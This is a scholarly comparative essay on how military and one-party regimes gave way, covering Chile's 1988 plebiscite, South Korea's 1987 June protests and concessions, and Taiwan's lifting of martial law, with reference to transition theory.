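This result differs from Przeworski's finding that a transition never happens under complete information. His softliners could always keep the status quo with no added difficulty, whereas these rulers find it harder and harder to maintain. Brazil fits the model only in part. The 1974 election results astonished the government, and in 1984 it still expected to win the electoral college, so its leaders did miscalculate, whether or not the theory requires it. They also never chose to allow a free presidential election,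 and instead lost an indirect one under rules they had written.

Hagopian blames the PDS defections on Maluf, while Skigin and Pérez-Liñán emphasize the demonstrations. The April vote came before Maluf's nomination, so he cannot have caused the whole split, though he may well have led politicians who had stayed away from that vote to defect. The protests failed to win a direct election, but they made loyalty to the government risky for politicians who would soon face voters again.

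The start of the opening supports O'Donnell and Schmitter's choice of Brazil as a clear case of rulers dividing first. Geisel's faction then restored the army's hierarchy, and the armed forces left office with their organization intact. The SNI, the part of the security apparatus that Golbery had built, also survived. Stepan and Fitzpatrick found that it offered its services to the new government in the first months of civilian rule, and the government accepted them.

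## Chile, 1988: a lost plebiscite and a junta that would not overturn it

General Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile for more than sixteen years, whereas Brazil's generals changed presidents every few years. The Chilean armed forces seized power on September 11, 1973, overthrowing the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, and then killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people. Pinochet commanded the army and soon became president as well. On October 5, 1988, Chileans voted on whether he should govern for another eight years. He lost, then asked his fellow commanders for the power to stay on anyway, and they refused.

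### Four commanders and a rule of unanimity

Robert Barros's *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) disputes most scholars' description of Pinochet as a personal dictator whose fellow commanders merely approved his decisions. Barros began his research with that view but abandoned it as he read the regime's internal records, including transcripts of the junta's taped meetings, which a retired officer lent him.

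The junta consisted of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and Carabineros, the national police. They first planned to rotate the leadership, but in 1974 and 1975 they agreed instead that Pinochet would hold executive power as president and the junta would make laws unanimously. Pinochet could therefore block a law but not make one alone. Barros traces these rules to the structure of the Chilean military, whose services had always been separate. No commander could give orders to the others, so they needed an agreed way to share power.

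The rules gave the commanders some protection from one another, but General Gustavo Leigh, the air force's first member of the junta, still lost his seat in 1978 after repeated disputes with Pinochet. The rules did not protect anyone outside the junta. Barros found that no institution could restrain the junta in its early years when its members agreed.

In the chapter *Constitutionalization without Transition*, Barros describes how the junta issued partial constitutional acts in 1976 to placate foreign critics, which started a serious argument among its members over how long the military should rule. Pinochet tried to combine executive and legislative power in his own hands, but the navy and air force commanders stopped him. The 1980 constitution was the compromise that ended the conflict. To outsiders it seemed only to prolong Pinochet's rule, because it left the junta unchanged.

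An early draft of the constitution made Pinochet president for sixteen years. *How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It* (Verdugo 2021) recounts that advisers warned him such a long term would look like a broken promise, since the regime had always presented itself as temporary. Pinochet accepted a plebiscite halfway through the term. In 1988 the junta would name a single candidate for the next eight years, and voters would say yes or no. If they said no, Pinochet would stay for one more year and the country would hold a competitive election. Voters ratified the constitution in September 1980, in a plebiscite that the government tightly controlled and held without a voter register (Swissinfo). Verdugo thinks Pinochet probably expected to win the 1988 vote in the same way.

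### The Constitutional Court's ruling of 1985

The constitution also created a Constitutional Court of seven judges, which had to approve the laws that set up the country's main institutions. The regime controlled every appointment and expected the court to approve whatever the junta sent it. In 1985 the junta sent it a bill to establish an electoral court, the only body that could supervise the plebiscite. Under the bill, the electoral court would not be established until after the plebiscite. The text of the constitution allowed this delay.

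On September 24, 1985, a majority of the judges ruled that the electoral court had to exist before the plebiscite. Eugenio Valenzuela, who wrote the decision, argued that a plebiscite without the court could not be legitimate, regardless of what a single clause said. In later rulings, the judges limited officials' discretion to cancel voters' registrations, struck down restrictions on political parties, and made the junta set the date of the vote in advance.

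Verdugo gives two reasons why the regime obeyed the court: Pinochet expected to win anyway, and attacking the court would have divided his supporters. Some of them thought only a supervised vote would give his victory any value, and they regarded the constitution as the regime's main legacy. Verdugo thinks defiance would have been more tempting if either reason had been missing. The regime still punished Valenzuela later by not reappointing him when his term expired.

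### From protest to registration

A deep economic crisis set off mass protests in 1983 that continued for several years without removing Pinochet. In August 1985 eleven parties, from the center-right to the center-left, signed a National Accord that demanded direct presidential elections in place of the plebiscite. General Fernando Matthei, who had replaced Leigh as air force commander, called the accord "interesting", but Pinochet rejected it. In September 1986 an armed group linked to the Communist Party ambushed Pinochet's motorcade but failed to kill him. The attack made it harder for moderates to present street protest as a peaceful route to democracy.

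Many opponents hesitated to take part in the plebiscite, since doing so meant accepting a constitution they considered illegitimate. By early 1988 most had decided they had no better way to remove Pinochet. Sixteen parties eventually joined the Command for the No. The Communists opposed registration and then voting, but gave way each time when their supporters wanted to take part.

Registration came first, because nearly half of the electorate had never voted. The nonpartisan Committee for Free Elections and the Catholic Church's Civic Crusade helped raise registration to more than 92 percent of eligible citizens, according to *Standing with Democracy over Military Dictatorship* by Merloe, an adviser to the National Democratic Institute (NDI). NDI, an American organization that supported the campaign, spent about $1.6 million on registration, polling and a parallel count, according to Kornbluh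 (2013) in *Oscars*.

The government had the mayors and almost all of television on its side. It gave each campaign fifteen minutes of airtime a night for 27 days. It scheduled the No broadcasts late, when it expected few people to watch, but the broadcasts became very popular. The Latin American Studies Association, a scholarly body, sent observers to the plebiscite. Their report, *Plebiscito*, credits the broadcasts with helping to turn a slight Yes majority among women and independent voters in June into a No majority by September.

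Pinochet dismissed unfavorable polls as biased and relied on others that had him winning. People around him helped hide the bad news. According to LASA, the board of one research center suppressed its own late-September poll, which correctly predicted a No victory. On voting day the newspaper *El Mercurio* published a different poll that put Yes ahead by the same margin.

The other commanders were less confident. Admiral José Merino of the navy preferred a civilian candidate, and Matthei suggested that Pinochet leave the army before running. *Plebiscito en Chile* (Mellado Prado 1989) also mentions the two services' doubts. The commanders gave in, but according to LASA they told Pinochet that he alone would be responsible for the result.

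### Two parallel counts

Chileans voted at more than 22,000 tables, and officials counted the ballots at each table in front of party representatives. Each representative received a form with the result, signed by the table's president and secretary. The No campaign recruited volunteers to cover every table and sent the forms' figures to its computers in Santiago. If the government altered a table's result, the opposition could produce the signed form.

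A complete count takes time, so the Committee for Free Elections used a sample of about a tenth of the tables, chosen to represent the whole country. Suppose the No share varies between tables with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The average of 2,200 randomly chosen tables then has a standard error of 12/√2,200, or about a quarter of a point, so an estimate of 55 percent would almost certainly be within one point of the truth. Even 600 tables, the minimum the committee required before publishing, would give a standard error of about half a point if the first tables to report were typical.

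The method came from the Philippines, where a citizens' group had used a parallel count to show that Ferdinand Marcos lost the 1986 presidential election. NDI took four Chileans to observe the legislative elections there in 1987. One was Andrés Allamand, a leader of National Renewal, a right-wing party that supported Pinochet in the plebiscite. Merloe notes that the committee also prepared for sabotage. It hid its data center, had each volunteer collect results from no more than 40 tables, and installed generators, which it needed when the power failed on election night. A few days before the vote, a bomb exploded at its public headquarters.

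### The night of October 5

Officers close to Pinochet had warned outsiders that he might not accept defeat. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that General Jorge Zincke, commander of the Santiago garrison, indirectly passed word of a plot to the Civic Crusade, which told the American embassy. Ambassador Harry Barnes reported that Pinochet would use violence to stop the process if No was likely to win. The Reagan administration privately warned Pinochet, the junta and senior officers, and the State Department expressed concern publicly on October 3.

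Voting ended at the first polling tables at about 5 p.m. Early in the evening, the government stopped sending the junta's members official results over the army's network. The table shows what the government and the committee told Chileans, based on LASA and, for the last row, Merloe.

| Time | Who announced | Votes counted | In the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 p.m. | Government | 79 tables | Yes |
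| 9 p.m. | Committee for Free Elections | 735 tables | No |
| 10 p.m. | Government | 677 tables | Yes |
| 2 a.m. | Government | Almost 72 percent of the vote | No |

Alberto Cardemil, the deputy interior minister, made the government's announcements. By 7:30 the opposition had recorded more than half a million votes, with No clearly ahead. Cardemil promised another report within the hour, but the hour passed without one, so the opposition published its own figures at nine. Another official called the television stations and threatened them with grave consequences if they broadcast the opposition's news. After Cardemil's second report, the state channel showed American comedies.

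Behind the delay, Interior Minister Sergio Fernández and other officials were considering a plan. According to LASA, they would use results from carefully selected voting tables to announce around midnight that Yes was winning, then call Yes supporters into central Santiago to celebrate. They would also withdraw the police and soldiers who had sealed off the center. If No voters came to defend their victory and fighting broke out, the government could declare a state of siege and suspend the count.

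The plan failed because the security forces stayed in place. LASA and Merloe report that Zincke refused to withdraw them. A CIA informant cited by Kornbluh said instead that the Carabineros refused an order to lift the cordon. Both accounts may be true, since soldiers and police were both on duty there. The Command for the No also asked its supporters to stay at home, and even the Communists complied, so the hardliners did not get the riot they needed.

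National Renewal's leaders had meanwhile seen the committee's figures. Adolfo Suárez, who had steered Spain's reform law through the Francoist Cortes, was in Santiago with NDI's observers, and he and others cited the two counts when they met the party. Allamand then telephoned military officers and told them his party would not support a fraud. At about midnight the party's president, Sergio Onofre Jarpa, said on television that No appeared to have a majority.

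The junta reached La Moneda, the presidential palace, at about one in the morning. On his way in, Matthei, who described his mission as defusing a bomb, told reporters that the No side seemed to have won. According to *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, a US Defense Intelligence Agency report, he said this to limit Pinochet's options.

The meeting began at 1:05 a.m. Pinochet was furious, and had a document giving him extraordinary powers ready for the members to sign. Fernández argued that 43 percent was really a victory. Pinochet spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei said he would never agree. When Pinochet asked again, Matthei answered that Pinochet had had his chance as the official candidate and had lost. General Rodolfo Stange of the Carabineros refused too, and so did General Humberto Gordon, who represented Pinochet's own army on the junta. Another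 general in the room collapsed from the tension with the first stage of a heart attack. At 2 a.m. Cardemil admitted that the No vote was ahead.

The DIA marked its report as unevaluated intelligence, and Matthei is the hero of the account, perhaps because much of it came from him. But LASA, without access to the secret document, also reported that the junta refused to sign. It added that Merino joined the others in telling Pinochet to accept defeat and follow the constitution.

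In its *Sentencia Plebiscito 1988* (1988), the new electoral court, the Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones, certified 3,967,579 votes for No, or 54.71 percent, and 3,119,110 for Yes, or 43.01 percent. The remaining ballots were blank or spoiled. Only 2.39 percent of registered voters did not vote. No won in 11 of the 13 regions, though its margin in thinly populated Aysén was seven votes.

### What the vote gave the commanders

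Some officers had good reason to fear a civilian government. In May 1988 the CIA reported that elements of the army had decided the No vote must not win. They feared that civilians would help the United States pursue abuses including the 1976 murder of Orlando Letelier, an exiled former minister whom the regime's agents killed with a car bomb in Washington.

The constitution gave the military considerable protection, including appointed senators and commanders whom a president could not easily dismiss. The commanders could expect to keep these advantages if they gave up power under its rules. If they had helped Pinochet cancel a vote that the constitution required, they would have discredited the document meant to protect them. They would also have had to hold down a population that knew it had won, while the United States was openly hostile.

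Merino and Matthei had doubts before the vote, but neither got the change he had asked for, and both accepted Pinochet's candidacy. After the vote they could oppose him without breaking with the regime, by declining to sign a decree. They also had more reason to expect one another's support. The DIA reported that Matthei had talked with Stange in general terms about a possible attempt to overturn the result, but that neither had spoken to Merino. In Przeworski's model, an insider defects once he expects enough others to do the same. Two published counts, Jarpa's statement and Matthei's own words at the palace door all raised that expectation within a few hours.

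Sources differ on whether the commanders needed the opposition's counts to learn the result. The DIA reported that after the government cut the commanders off, they depended on the No campaign's figures, whereas LASA says that Matthei and Stange also had figures from their own services. Either way, they could not have learned from a private report that the whole country knew the result too.

### Rules, miscalculation and organization

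Barros concludes that a dictatorship can bind itself when power rests with several people rather than one. The events of the night partly support him. Pinochet could not lawfully take emergency powers on his own, and the men whose signatures he needed led forces he did not command. The unanimity rule let each commander refuse, but it does not explain why they refused that night when they had not used the rule to block his candidacy. Verdugo thinks Barros goes too far in comparing these arrangements to constitutionalism, though he accepts that the junta's disagreements shaped what Pinochet could do. The theory also does not cover Zincke's refusal, because he was an army general disobeying his own superiors.

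Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, classes Pinochet among rulers who overestimate their popularity, call a vote, manipulate it too little and lose. Treisman defines a mistake as choosing a course when another feasible one had a better expected result. Pinochet misjudged the voters, and his confidence helps to explain why he tolerated the court's rulings. It is less clear what he should have done instead. He had committed himself to the plebiscite eight years earlier, when the promise helped to hold his supporters together. A civilian candidate might have done better, but the right also lost badly with civilian candidates in 1989. A ruler who has misjudged an election can also still cancel it, as Pinochet tried to do.

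Genaro Arriagada, who directed the No campaign, called the 2012 film *No* a caricature because it credited the victory largely to clever advertising and ignored the work of registering voters and watching the polls. This work mattered most after the polls closed. Without it, Cardemil's results from 677 tables would have been the only national figures available at ten o'clock, and National Renewal would have had little reason to contradict its own government. The organizers could prove that Pinochet had lost, but they still depended on divisions among the rulers to make him leave.

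Chile therefore fits O'Donnell and Schmitter's thesis less neatly than Brazil does. Years of disagreement among the commanders produced the rules that led to the plebiscite. But the regime stayed together behind Pinochet until voters rejected him, and his colleagues openly opposed him only after that.

### The amendments and election of 1989

On October 6 Pinochet appeared on television in uniform, after a month in civilian clothes. According to Barros's final chapter, *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile*, Pinochet told the country that it had decided only who would lead it, and that the constitution and its timetable still stood. He and the junta would remain in office until March 1990. Some on the left demanded his immediate resignation, and the Christian Democrats called for early elections, but neither happened.

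The opposition did get negotiations. Within days the Christian Democrats and National Renewal had each published proposals for constitutional reform, and in December a new interior minister, Carlos Cáceres, announced talks with the parties. The opposition bargained from a weak position, because any amendment needed the junta's agreement and another plebiscite, and it had an election to prepare for. But National Renewal was a useful partner, since many politicians on the right also disliked the military's supervision of elected governments and the number of appointed senators.

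In July 1989 voters approved 54 amendments to the constitution. According to Verdugo, these lowered the majorities that a future congress would need to change important laws left by the junta and eased some other restrictions, but strengthened certain military prerogatives in return. This was an extrication, because the rulers settled the terms while they still held power. The opposition accepted a constitution it had called illegitimate, and the 1978 amnesty remained in force.

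Some of Pinochet's followers wanted him to run in the presidential election of December 14, 1989, but Jaime Guzmán, who had helped write the constitution, said it barred him. The opposition parties chose Patricio Aylwin, a Christian Democrat. The encyclopedia article *1989 Chilean general election* attributes the choice to his party's weight in the coalition and to the prominence he had gained as its spokesman in the plebiscite. Aylwin won about 55 percent of the vote, almost the same share that No had won in the plebiscite. He took office on March 11, 1990. Pinochet remained in command of the army until March 1998.

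## South Korea, 1987: mass protest and the June 29 Declaration

South Korea's military rulers gave way to mass protests, whereas Pinochet's colleagues turned on him after he lost a vote that his own constitution required. On two days in June 1987, more than a million people demonstrated against President Chun Doo-hwan. On June 29, his chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, accepted their main demand, a direct presidential election.

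An open split had already failed to produce democracy in South Korea. *If At First You Don't Succeed*, a Stanford University paper, describes how strikes and student protests in 1979 divided Park Chung-hee's dictatorship between hardliners who wanted to use force and softliners who favored some compromise. Park's intelligence chief then shot him dead, and a provisional government promised free elections. Chun, a general and protégé of Park, took control of the army in December 1979 and of the government in May 1980.

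### A president with a fixed term

Chun tried to distinguish himself from Park, whose constitution had let him rule indefinitely. Chun presented his 1980 constitution as a step toward democracy, as Kimura (2012) explains in *第５共和国の対民主化運動戦略*, a Japanese study of the regime's strategy against the democracy movement. The constitution limited the president to a single seven-year term, and no amendment could extend the term of the sitting president. Chun had therefore committed himself to leaving office in early 1988.

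An electoral college would choose Chun's successor, and Chun controlled who could compete. His government banned 567 people from politics, including almost every prominent opposition leader. In 1981 he won more than 90 percent of the electors against little-known opponents. The largest legal opposition party criticized the government but seldom asked for a new constitution.

From 1983 the government gradually lifted the bans. In 1985 a new party, backed by the opposition leaders Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung, defeated the tamer opposition party in legislative elections and made direct presidential elections its first goal. In the terms of Przeworski's liberalization game, the rulers had offered a place in a broadened dictatorship to their opponents, who used the opening to organize against it.

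### From the April decision to the June protests

The ruling Democratic Justice Party answered the demand for direct elections by proposing a parliamentary system, and the two sides could not agree. On April 13, 1987, Chun halted the talks and announced that the existing electoral college would choose the next president. Time reported that Kim Young-sam warned of "resistance and uprisings", and that Cardinal Stephen Kim Sou-hwan of Seoul expected the country to be "soaked with tear gas once again".

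A death in police custody turned anger at this decision into a wider campaign. Park Jong-chul, a student at Seoul National University, had died in January when police tortured him with water to make him reveal where a fellow activist was hiding. The authorities first blamed shock, then admitted torture but named only two officers. On May 18 the Catholic Priests' Association for Justice revealed that the authorities had concealed the involvement of other officers. Opposition politicians, clergy and dissident groups soon formed a joint organization, which called demonstrations for June 10, the day the ruling party was to nominate Roh for president.

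Cho (2024), in *Seeds of Mobilization*, estimates that 240,000 people in 22 cities took part that day. About 1.5 million people in 16 cities joined rallies against the use of tear gas on June 18, and 1.8 million in 33 cities marched on June 26. These counts are rough, but the spread of the protests is harder to dispute. Several of the cities had not seen such demonstrations before.

Office workers in central Seoul, whom journalists called the "necktie brigade", joined the students or cheered them on. Thomas Dunlop, the political counselor at the American embassy, described this new support in an interview published by ADST (2013), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. Students had rioted every spring since 1980, he said, and shopkeepers usually tired of them within days, but in 1987 the public took the students' side because people doubted that Chun would leave office.

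### Why the troops stayed in their barracks

*Intra-Military Divisions and Democratization in South Korea* recounts that Chun ordered the military to prepare to enforce martial law. According to Dunlop, Chun decided late on June 18 or early the next morning to declare it. The police chief in Busan, the second-largest city, had asked for soldiers because his men were exhausted. Chun told the prime minister to announce martial law in a midnight broadcast on June 19.

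Meanwhile the American ambassador, James Lilley, was trying to deliver a letter from President Ronald Reagan to Chun. Chun's officials at first refused to arrange a meeting and suggested that the embassy mail the letter. Lilley saw Chun alone on the afternoon of June 19. The letter warned that canceling the coming election would severely strain the alliance, and Lilley added that martial law would be a disaster. He was back at the embassy by 4:40 p.m., and within about two hours the radio announced that the prime minister would not speak.

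American pressure alone doesn't explain why Chun gave way, though the timing of the American message makes it look decisive. Dunlop doubted that it was. He later learned that some of Chun's top military leaders had given Chun the same advice, and he thought the combined pressure was more than Chun could withstand. Kimura adds that Washington had opposed harsh repression from early in Chun's rule, and that Park had refused to change course when relations with the United States were worse.

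The CIA's *The South Korean Military* (1987), an assessment written in November, reports that senior commanders argued against martial law because they believed they could not sustain it against strong popular opposition. The embassy reported that some of them had been undecided until the Americans warned of the consequences, and then strongly urged Chun not to act. So Washington's warnings may have influenced him partly through his own generals. The heads of the Special Forces and of the Defense Security Command, the military intelligence agency Chun had led when he seized power, both opposed using force.

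Officers also remembered Gwangju, the southwestern city where Chun had sent special forces against protesters in May 1980 and residents had seized weapons and fought back. Officials counted just over 200 civilian deaths, while dissidents and human rights groups put the number well above 1,000. Many senior officers blamed Chun for the lasting damage to the army's reputation and hoped his departure would repair it. They also feared that another military intervention would cost Seoul the 1988 Olympics. According to Asia Times (2020), Reagan's letter appealed to worries about both the Games and North Korea.

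Yet Gwangju also shows that a large protest does not by itself prevent a massacre. Kimura argues that crowds can almost never match an army's physical force, but they matter because they make it politically riskier to use that force, especially when much of the public regards their cause as legitimate. The army could isolate one provincial city in 1980, but in 1987 it would have had to hold dozens of cities against a movement that included the middle class.

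The CIA warned that its judgments about the generals rested largely on "impressionistic reporting", and Dunlop was speaking nine years later, but in both accounts senior officers advised against martial law. Neither account describes officers refusing an order or threatening to remove Chun, who changed his mind before anyone had to disobey him.

The crisis continued after the broadcast was canceled. The next day, about 7,000 protesters in Busan commandeered 58 city buses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Protesters Defy Korea Warning* (1987). Roh hinted that he might withdraw as the ruling party's candidate.

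### Eight concessions

Roh went on television on June 29 and accepted nearly everything the opposition had asked for. Observers had expected the government to offer as little as it could, The New Republic reported. The table lists his eight promises and the CIA's account of how officers regarded them.

| Subject | Roh's promise | Officers' views |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency | Amend the constitution to allow a direct election | Most preferred the old system, but many accepted the change as a way to stop the unrest |
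| Election law | Rewrite it to ensure a fair contest | Many expected the ruling party to tilt it in its own favor |
| Political rights | Restore Kim Dae-jung's rights and free political detainees | Strong opposition |
| Basic rights | Strengthen constitutional protections and limit detention | Fear of more student and labor unrest |
| Press | Abolish the Basic Press Law, which permitted censorship | Added to worries about the political climate |
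| Local government | Create elected local councils | Unknown |
| Dialogue | Hold more talks between the parties | Probably acceptable if the ruling party did not appear to concede too much |
| Crime | Renew efforts against common criminals | Objections unlikely |

The parties agreed on a new constitution in September, and 93 percent of voters approved it in October. The government restored Kim Dae-jung's rights in July and had released about 2,000 detainees and suspects by November. It stopped enforcing the press law but had not yet repealed it.

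### Whose declaration was it?

Roh presented the decision as his own and said conversations with prominent citizens had persuaded him. Many observers therefore saw a softliner breaking with a hardline president. This version helped his campaign. According to Country Studies, the campaign relied on the declaration's appeal and portrayed the former four-star general as an "ordinary man".

Members of Chun's circle later said that Chun, not Roh, decided to accept a direct election, and that he persuaded a reluctant Roh and let him announce it so that the candidate would receive the credit. By June 1989 the South Korean monthly *Wolgan Choson* had published an article whose title called the declaration Chun's work. Both camps had reasons to slant their accounts. Roh needed to distance himself from an unpopular president, while Chun had fallen into disgrace by late 1988 and stood to gain from a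 reputation as the man who had granted democracy.

Events at the time fit cooperation between Chun and Roh better than a revolt by Roh. Chun endorsed the whole package two days after Roh's speech. The defense minister, Chong Ho-yong, lined up support for it in the army. As early as 1985, Chong had advised Roh to keep his distance from Chun if he wanted popular support. Chun's quick approval doesn't prove that he planned the package, because he might also have endorsed it if Roh had rebelled and the decision could no longer be reversed. But nobody has identified a group around Roh that defied Chun before the speech.

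If Chun planned or approved the declaration, he took the hardline position in April and the softline position in June. He would then have changed position because he revised his estimate of the consequences of repression, not because a rival faction defeated him. In Przeworski's account, softliners bargain with opposition moderates first, but Roh made his announcement without doing so.

Several scholars reject the idea that the regime split before the June 29 Declaration. In *Korean Democratization and Civil Society* (2000), Sunhyuk Kim calls this idea "extremely dubious", because Chun's influence in the ruling group remained strong and no visible softliners challenged him. He also warns against treating the declaration as the cause of the transition merely because it came immediately before. In *Democratization in South Korea during 1979-1987* (1997), Dukhong Kim also finds no significant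 division within the regime. Kimura notes that the rivalry between Chun and Roh became pronounced only after Roh took office, too late to explain what the government did in 1987.

The officers' objections to martial law were a disagreement inside the regime, and a loose reading of O'Donnell and Schmitter's phrase "direct or indirect" could cover it. But the CIA reported that public support for the students in June led even some hardline officers to favor limited reform. In this respect South Korea resembles Argentina in Mainwaring's account, where softliners emerged as protest weakened the regime. The officers also wanted much less change than the protesters did, and most still thought a retired general should be the next president.

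An article from the Middle East Institute, a Washington research center, falls between the two accounts. It argues that the movement began from below but succeeded through a compromise among elites. The claim about compromise fits the constitutional talks after the declaration better than it fits the decision to concede.

### The summer strikes

Workers immediately used the opening to demand higher pay and independent unions, holding thousands of strikes from July to September in what Koreans call the Great Workers' Struggle. Since these strikes followed the declaration, they could not have forced it. They are closer to the "popular upsurge" that O'Donnell and Schmitter expected after an opening, although South Korea had also had a large upsurge before the declaration.

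Cho traces the country's capacity for protest to the dictatorship's own development policies. The state had concentrated workers in industrial complexes, where strikes could spread, and had expanded the universities that supplied the student movement. The new constitution recognized workers' rights to strike and to bargain collectively. The strikes alarmed officers, and in November the CIA still listed renewed labor unrest among the events that might lead the military to intervene.

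### How Roh won the direct election

The army had not promised to accept every result. In July its chief of staff told foreign reporters that "something unhappy" would happen if Kim Dae-jung ran for president. Kim, whom a military court had sentenced to death in 1980, tried to reassure the officers. He supported an investigation of Gwangju and compensation for the victims, but promised not to seek retribution or prosecute those responsible. Moderates offer softliners this kind of guarantee, though Kim gave his in a campaign rather than in a pact.

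Kim Dae-jung and Kim Young-sam could not agree on which of them should run, so both did. Activists were also divided. Kim Tae-hun (2017), in *1985-87년 개헌·대선국면과 민중운동*, distinguishes those who gave critical support to one of the opposition candidates, those who demanded a single opposition candidate, and those who wanted an independent candidate from the popular movement. On December 16, Roh won with a smaller share of the vote than the two Kims received together.

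| Candidate | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Roh Tae-woo | 36.6% |
| Kim Young-sam | 28.0% |
| Kim Dae-jung | 27.1% |
| Kim Jong-pil | 8.1% |

There was no run-off, so Roh did not need a majority. If Kim Dae-jung had withdrawn, Kim Young-sam could have closed the 8.6-point gap with Roh by gaining 32 percent of Kim Dae-jung's voters, provided the rest stayed at home. A single opposition candidate would therefore have had a good chance of winning, although some of each Kim's supporters might have preferred Roh to the other Kim.

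According to the elite-led account of the transition, the rulers conceded because they expected the opposition to divide. The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong similarly argue that ruling parties can concede democracy because they expect to keep winning. The June 29 package restored Kim Dae-jung's rights over the army's strong objections, which made a contest between the two Kims possible. But the rulers could not have been sure of the result. American intelligence files obtained by the South China Morning Post indicate that the rulers also prepared to rig the election. Park Chul-un, Roh's closest aide, called the reports "groundless".

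Direct elections let Roh claim a mandate that the electoral college could never have given him, but they did not protect Chun. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chun* (1988), he had expected to remain safe and influential through his handpicked successor and a "council of elders". Opposition parties won a majority in the legislature in April 1988, and by November Chun had publicly apologized for his government's crimes and left the capital for the countryside. Courts tried both him and Roh years later. Chun had relied on a friend in office for his safety, and Przeworski thought that this sort of personal assurance could not hold.

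## Taiwan, 1986 to 1996: a ruling party that opened and kept winning

Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang (KMT), lifted martial law in 1987 and then won every national election until 2000. Unlike Roh Tae-woo, who won South Korea's direct election because his opponents were divided, the KMT did not need a split opposition. It had governed the island since 1949, when it lost the Chinese civil war and retreated from the mainland. When it lifted martial law, it still controlled the army, the security police, broadcasting and a party organization that had enrolled almost 18 percent of adult men.

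### Local elections and the first opposition

The KMT had organized itself on Leninist lines, with cells, a dominant leader and party branches throughout the state. But the 1947 constitution promised competitive elections, and the party justified suspending them by citing the unfinished war with the communists. Legislators elected on the mainland in the 1940s therefore kept their seats for decades. Mainlanders made up about 15 percent of the population but ran the government.

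The KMT allowed local elections from 1950. Chu (2012) explains in *The Taiwan Factor* that the party kept at least two local factions in each district competing for offices and favors. Whichever faction won, the KMT won too, and the rivalry left little room for outsiders. The party treated national opponents more harshly. In 1960, the authorities arrested the publisher Lei Chen when he was about to help launch a new party, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison (Ketagalan Media, 2017).

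Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971. Starting in 1972, the KMT let voters choose a few national representatives to recover some legitimacy. These seats made up less than a third of the total until 1991, according to Wang Fu-chang's *Ethnic politics and democratic transition in Taiwan*, so the party could lose all of them and keep its majority. But the campaigns gave its critics a national platform. Independents known as the *dangwai*, or "outside the party", did well in the local and provincial elections of 1977.

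In December 1979 a human rights rally in Kaohsiung ended in clashes with police, and the government imprisoned the opposition movement's leaders. *Elite Politics in the Process of Taiwan's Regime Change (1984-1987)* (You 1993) dates the hardliners' best years from this crackdown. The hardliners were concentrated in the army and the security services. In February 1980 someone murdered the mother and two daughters of Lin Yi-hsiung, one of the jailed leaders, and many people suspected security agents. The opposition survived the repression and won about 30 percent of the vote in the 1985 local elections, when all eleven of its nominees for Taipei's city council won seats.

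### Chiang Ching-kuo's decisions of 1986 and 1987

President Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of the regime's founder Chiang Kai-shek, had begun to weaken the hardliners by removing General Wang Sheng, a leading figure on the far right, from the department that ran political work in the army. The security services then discredited themselves in 1984, when gunmen killed Henry Liu, a biographer of the president, at his home in California. Investigators traced the order to the head of Taiwan's military intelligence.

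The same year, dangwai politicians founded a policy research association that looked like the beginnings of a party. The KMT persuaded friendly academics to register a similar association first, because the law allowed only one in each field, and then declared the dangwai association illegal. The political scientist Hu Fu and three other liberal intellectuals offered to mediate. On May 10, 1986, they brought three KMT officials and the opposition's leaders together for a dinner that lasted five or six hours. The KMT agreed to tolerate the association and its local branches, and the two sides put off the question of registration. In You's account, this was a victory for the KMT's softliners. A second dinner achieved little, and the two sides postponed the third indefinitely after a court sentenced three opposition figures for libel.

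On September 28, 1986, the opposition founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), in breach of martial law. The security services reportedly had a list of 140 people to arrest. Chiang consulted party, government, military and security leaders the next day, but no record of their advice had come out by the time of You's account. Hu suggested that the government treat the party as still being formed, which would give officials a reason not to act, and the KMT accepted.

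On October 7 Chiang told Katharine Graham, who chaired the Washington Post, that his government would soon propose lifting martial law. According to Taiwan Communiqué (1986), a newsletter sympathetic to the opposition, he also complained that the new party had "no concept of our nation". He required any new party to respect the constitution, oppose communism and have no ties to the Taiwanese independence movement overseas. He also had to calm his own side, and told the KMT's leaders that lashing out over small matters could ruin larger plans. The DPP answered by promising peaceful reform and avoiding the subject of independence. You compares the exchange to a pact, though not a solid one.

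Martial law ended on July 15, 1987, but the KMT kept many other controls. A new National Security Law prohibited public assemblies and groups from advocating communism or the division of national territory. It also barred civilians convicted under martial law from appealing their convictions, which spared the army and security services embarrassment and possible revenge. The hardliners got this guarantee from their own president, whereas in Przeworski's extrication game opposition moderates offer such guarantees.

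Chiang's supporters describe all this as a plan, and point out that in the spring of 1986 he had appointed twelve senior party members to study reform. Taiwan Today, a government publication, presented the party's resolution of October 15 to end martial law as the result of their long deliberation. You disagrees, because the group's proposals in June were vague and it endorsed the end of martial law only after Chiang had announced it. The decision therefore did not come from the committee, but Chiang may still have made up his mind before the DPP forced the issue.

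### Lee Teng-hui and the non-mainstream faction

Chiang died in January 1988. Lee Teng-hui, his vice president, became the first president born in Taiwan, but he had little power base of his own. His followers became known as the mainstream faction. The non-mainstream faction included many senior mainlanders in the party, army and cabinet.

The factions fought openly over the presidential election of March 1990. The KMT nominated Lee in February with Lee Yuan-tsu as his running mate. The non-mainstream faction put forward Lin Yang-kang, a Taiwanese-born politician who headed the judiciary, and Chiang Wei-kuo, a half-brother of the late president. The National Assembly, which would choose between them, consisted of some 670 aging members elected on the mainland and 84 elected in Taiwan in 1986, according to Taiwan Communiqué (1990). Lin withdrew on March 9, leaving Lee unopposed.

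A week later, students began a sit-in at the Chiang Kai-shek Memorial Hall in Taipei. Sound Traces' *Wild Lily Student Movement* puts the peak at nearly 6,000 students, while Taiwan Today counted about 9,000 students and other citizens. They demanded the dissolution of the National Assembly, an end to the emergency provisions that had overridden the constitution since 1948, a conference on national affairs and a timetable for reform. Chinese troops had killed demonstrators in Beijing only nine months before. The Diplomat's *The Lasting Legacy of Taiwan's 1990 Wild Lily Movement* (2025) points out that the emergency provisions still gave Lee legal authority to repress the protest in Taipei.

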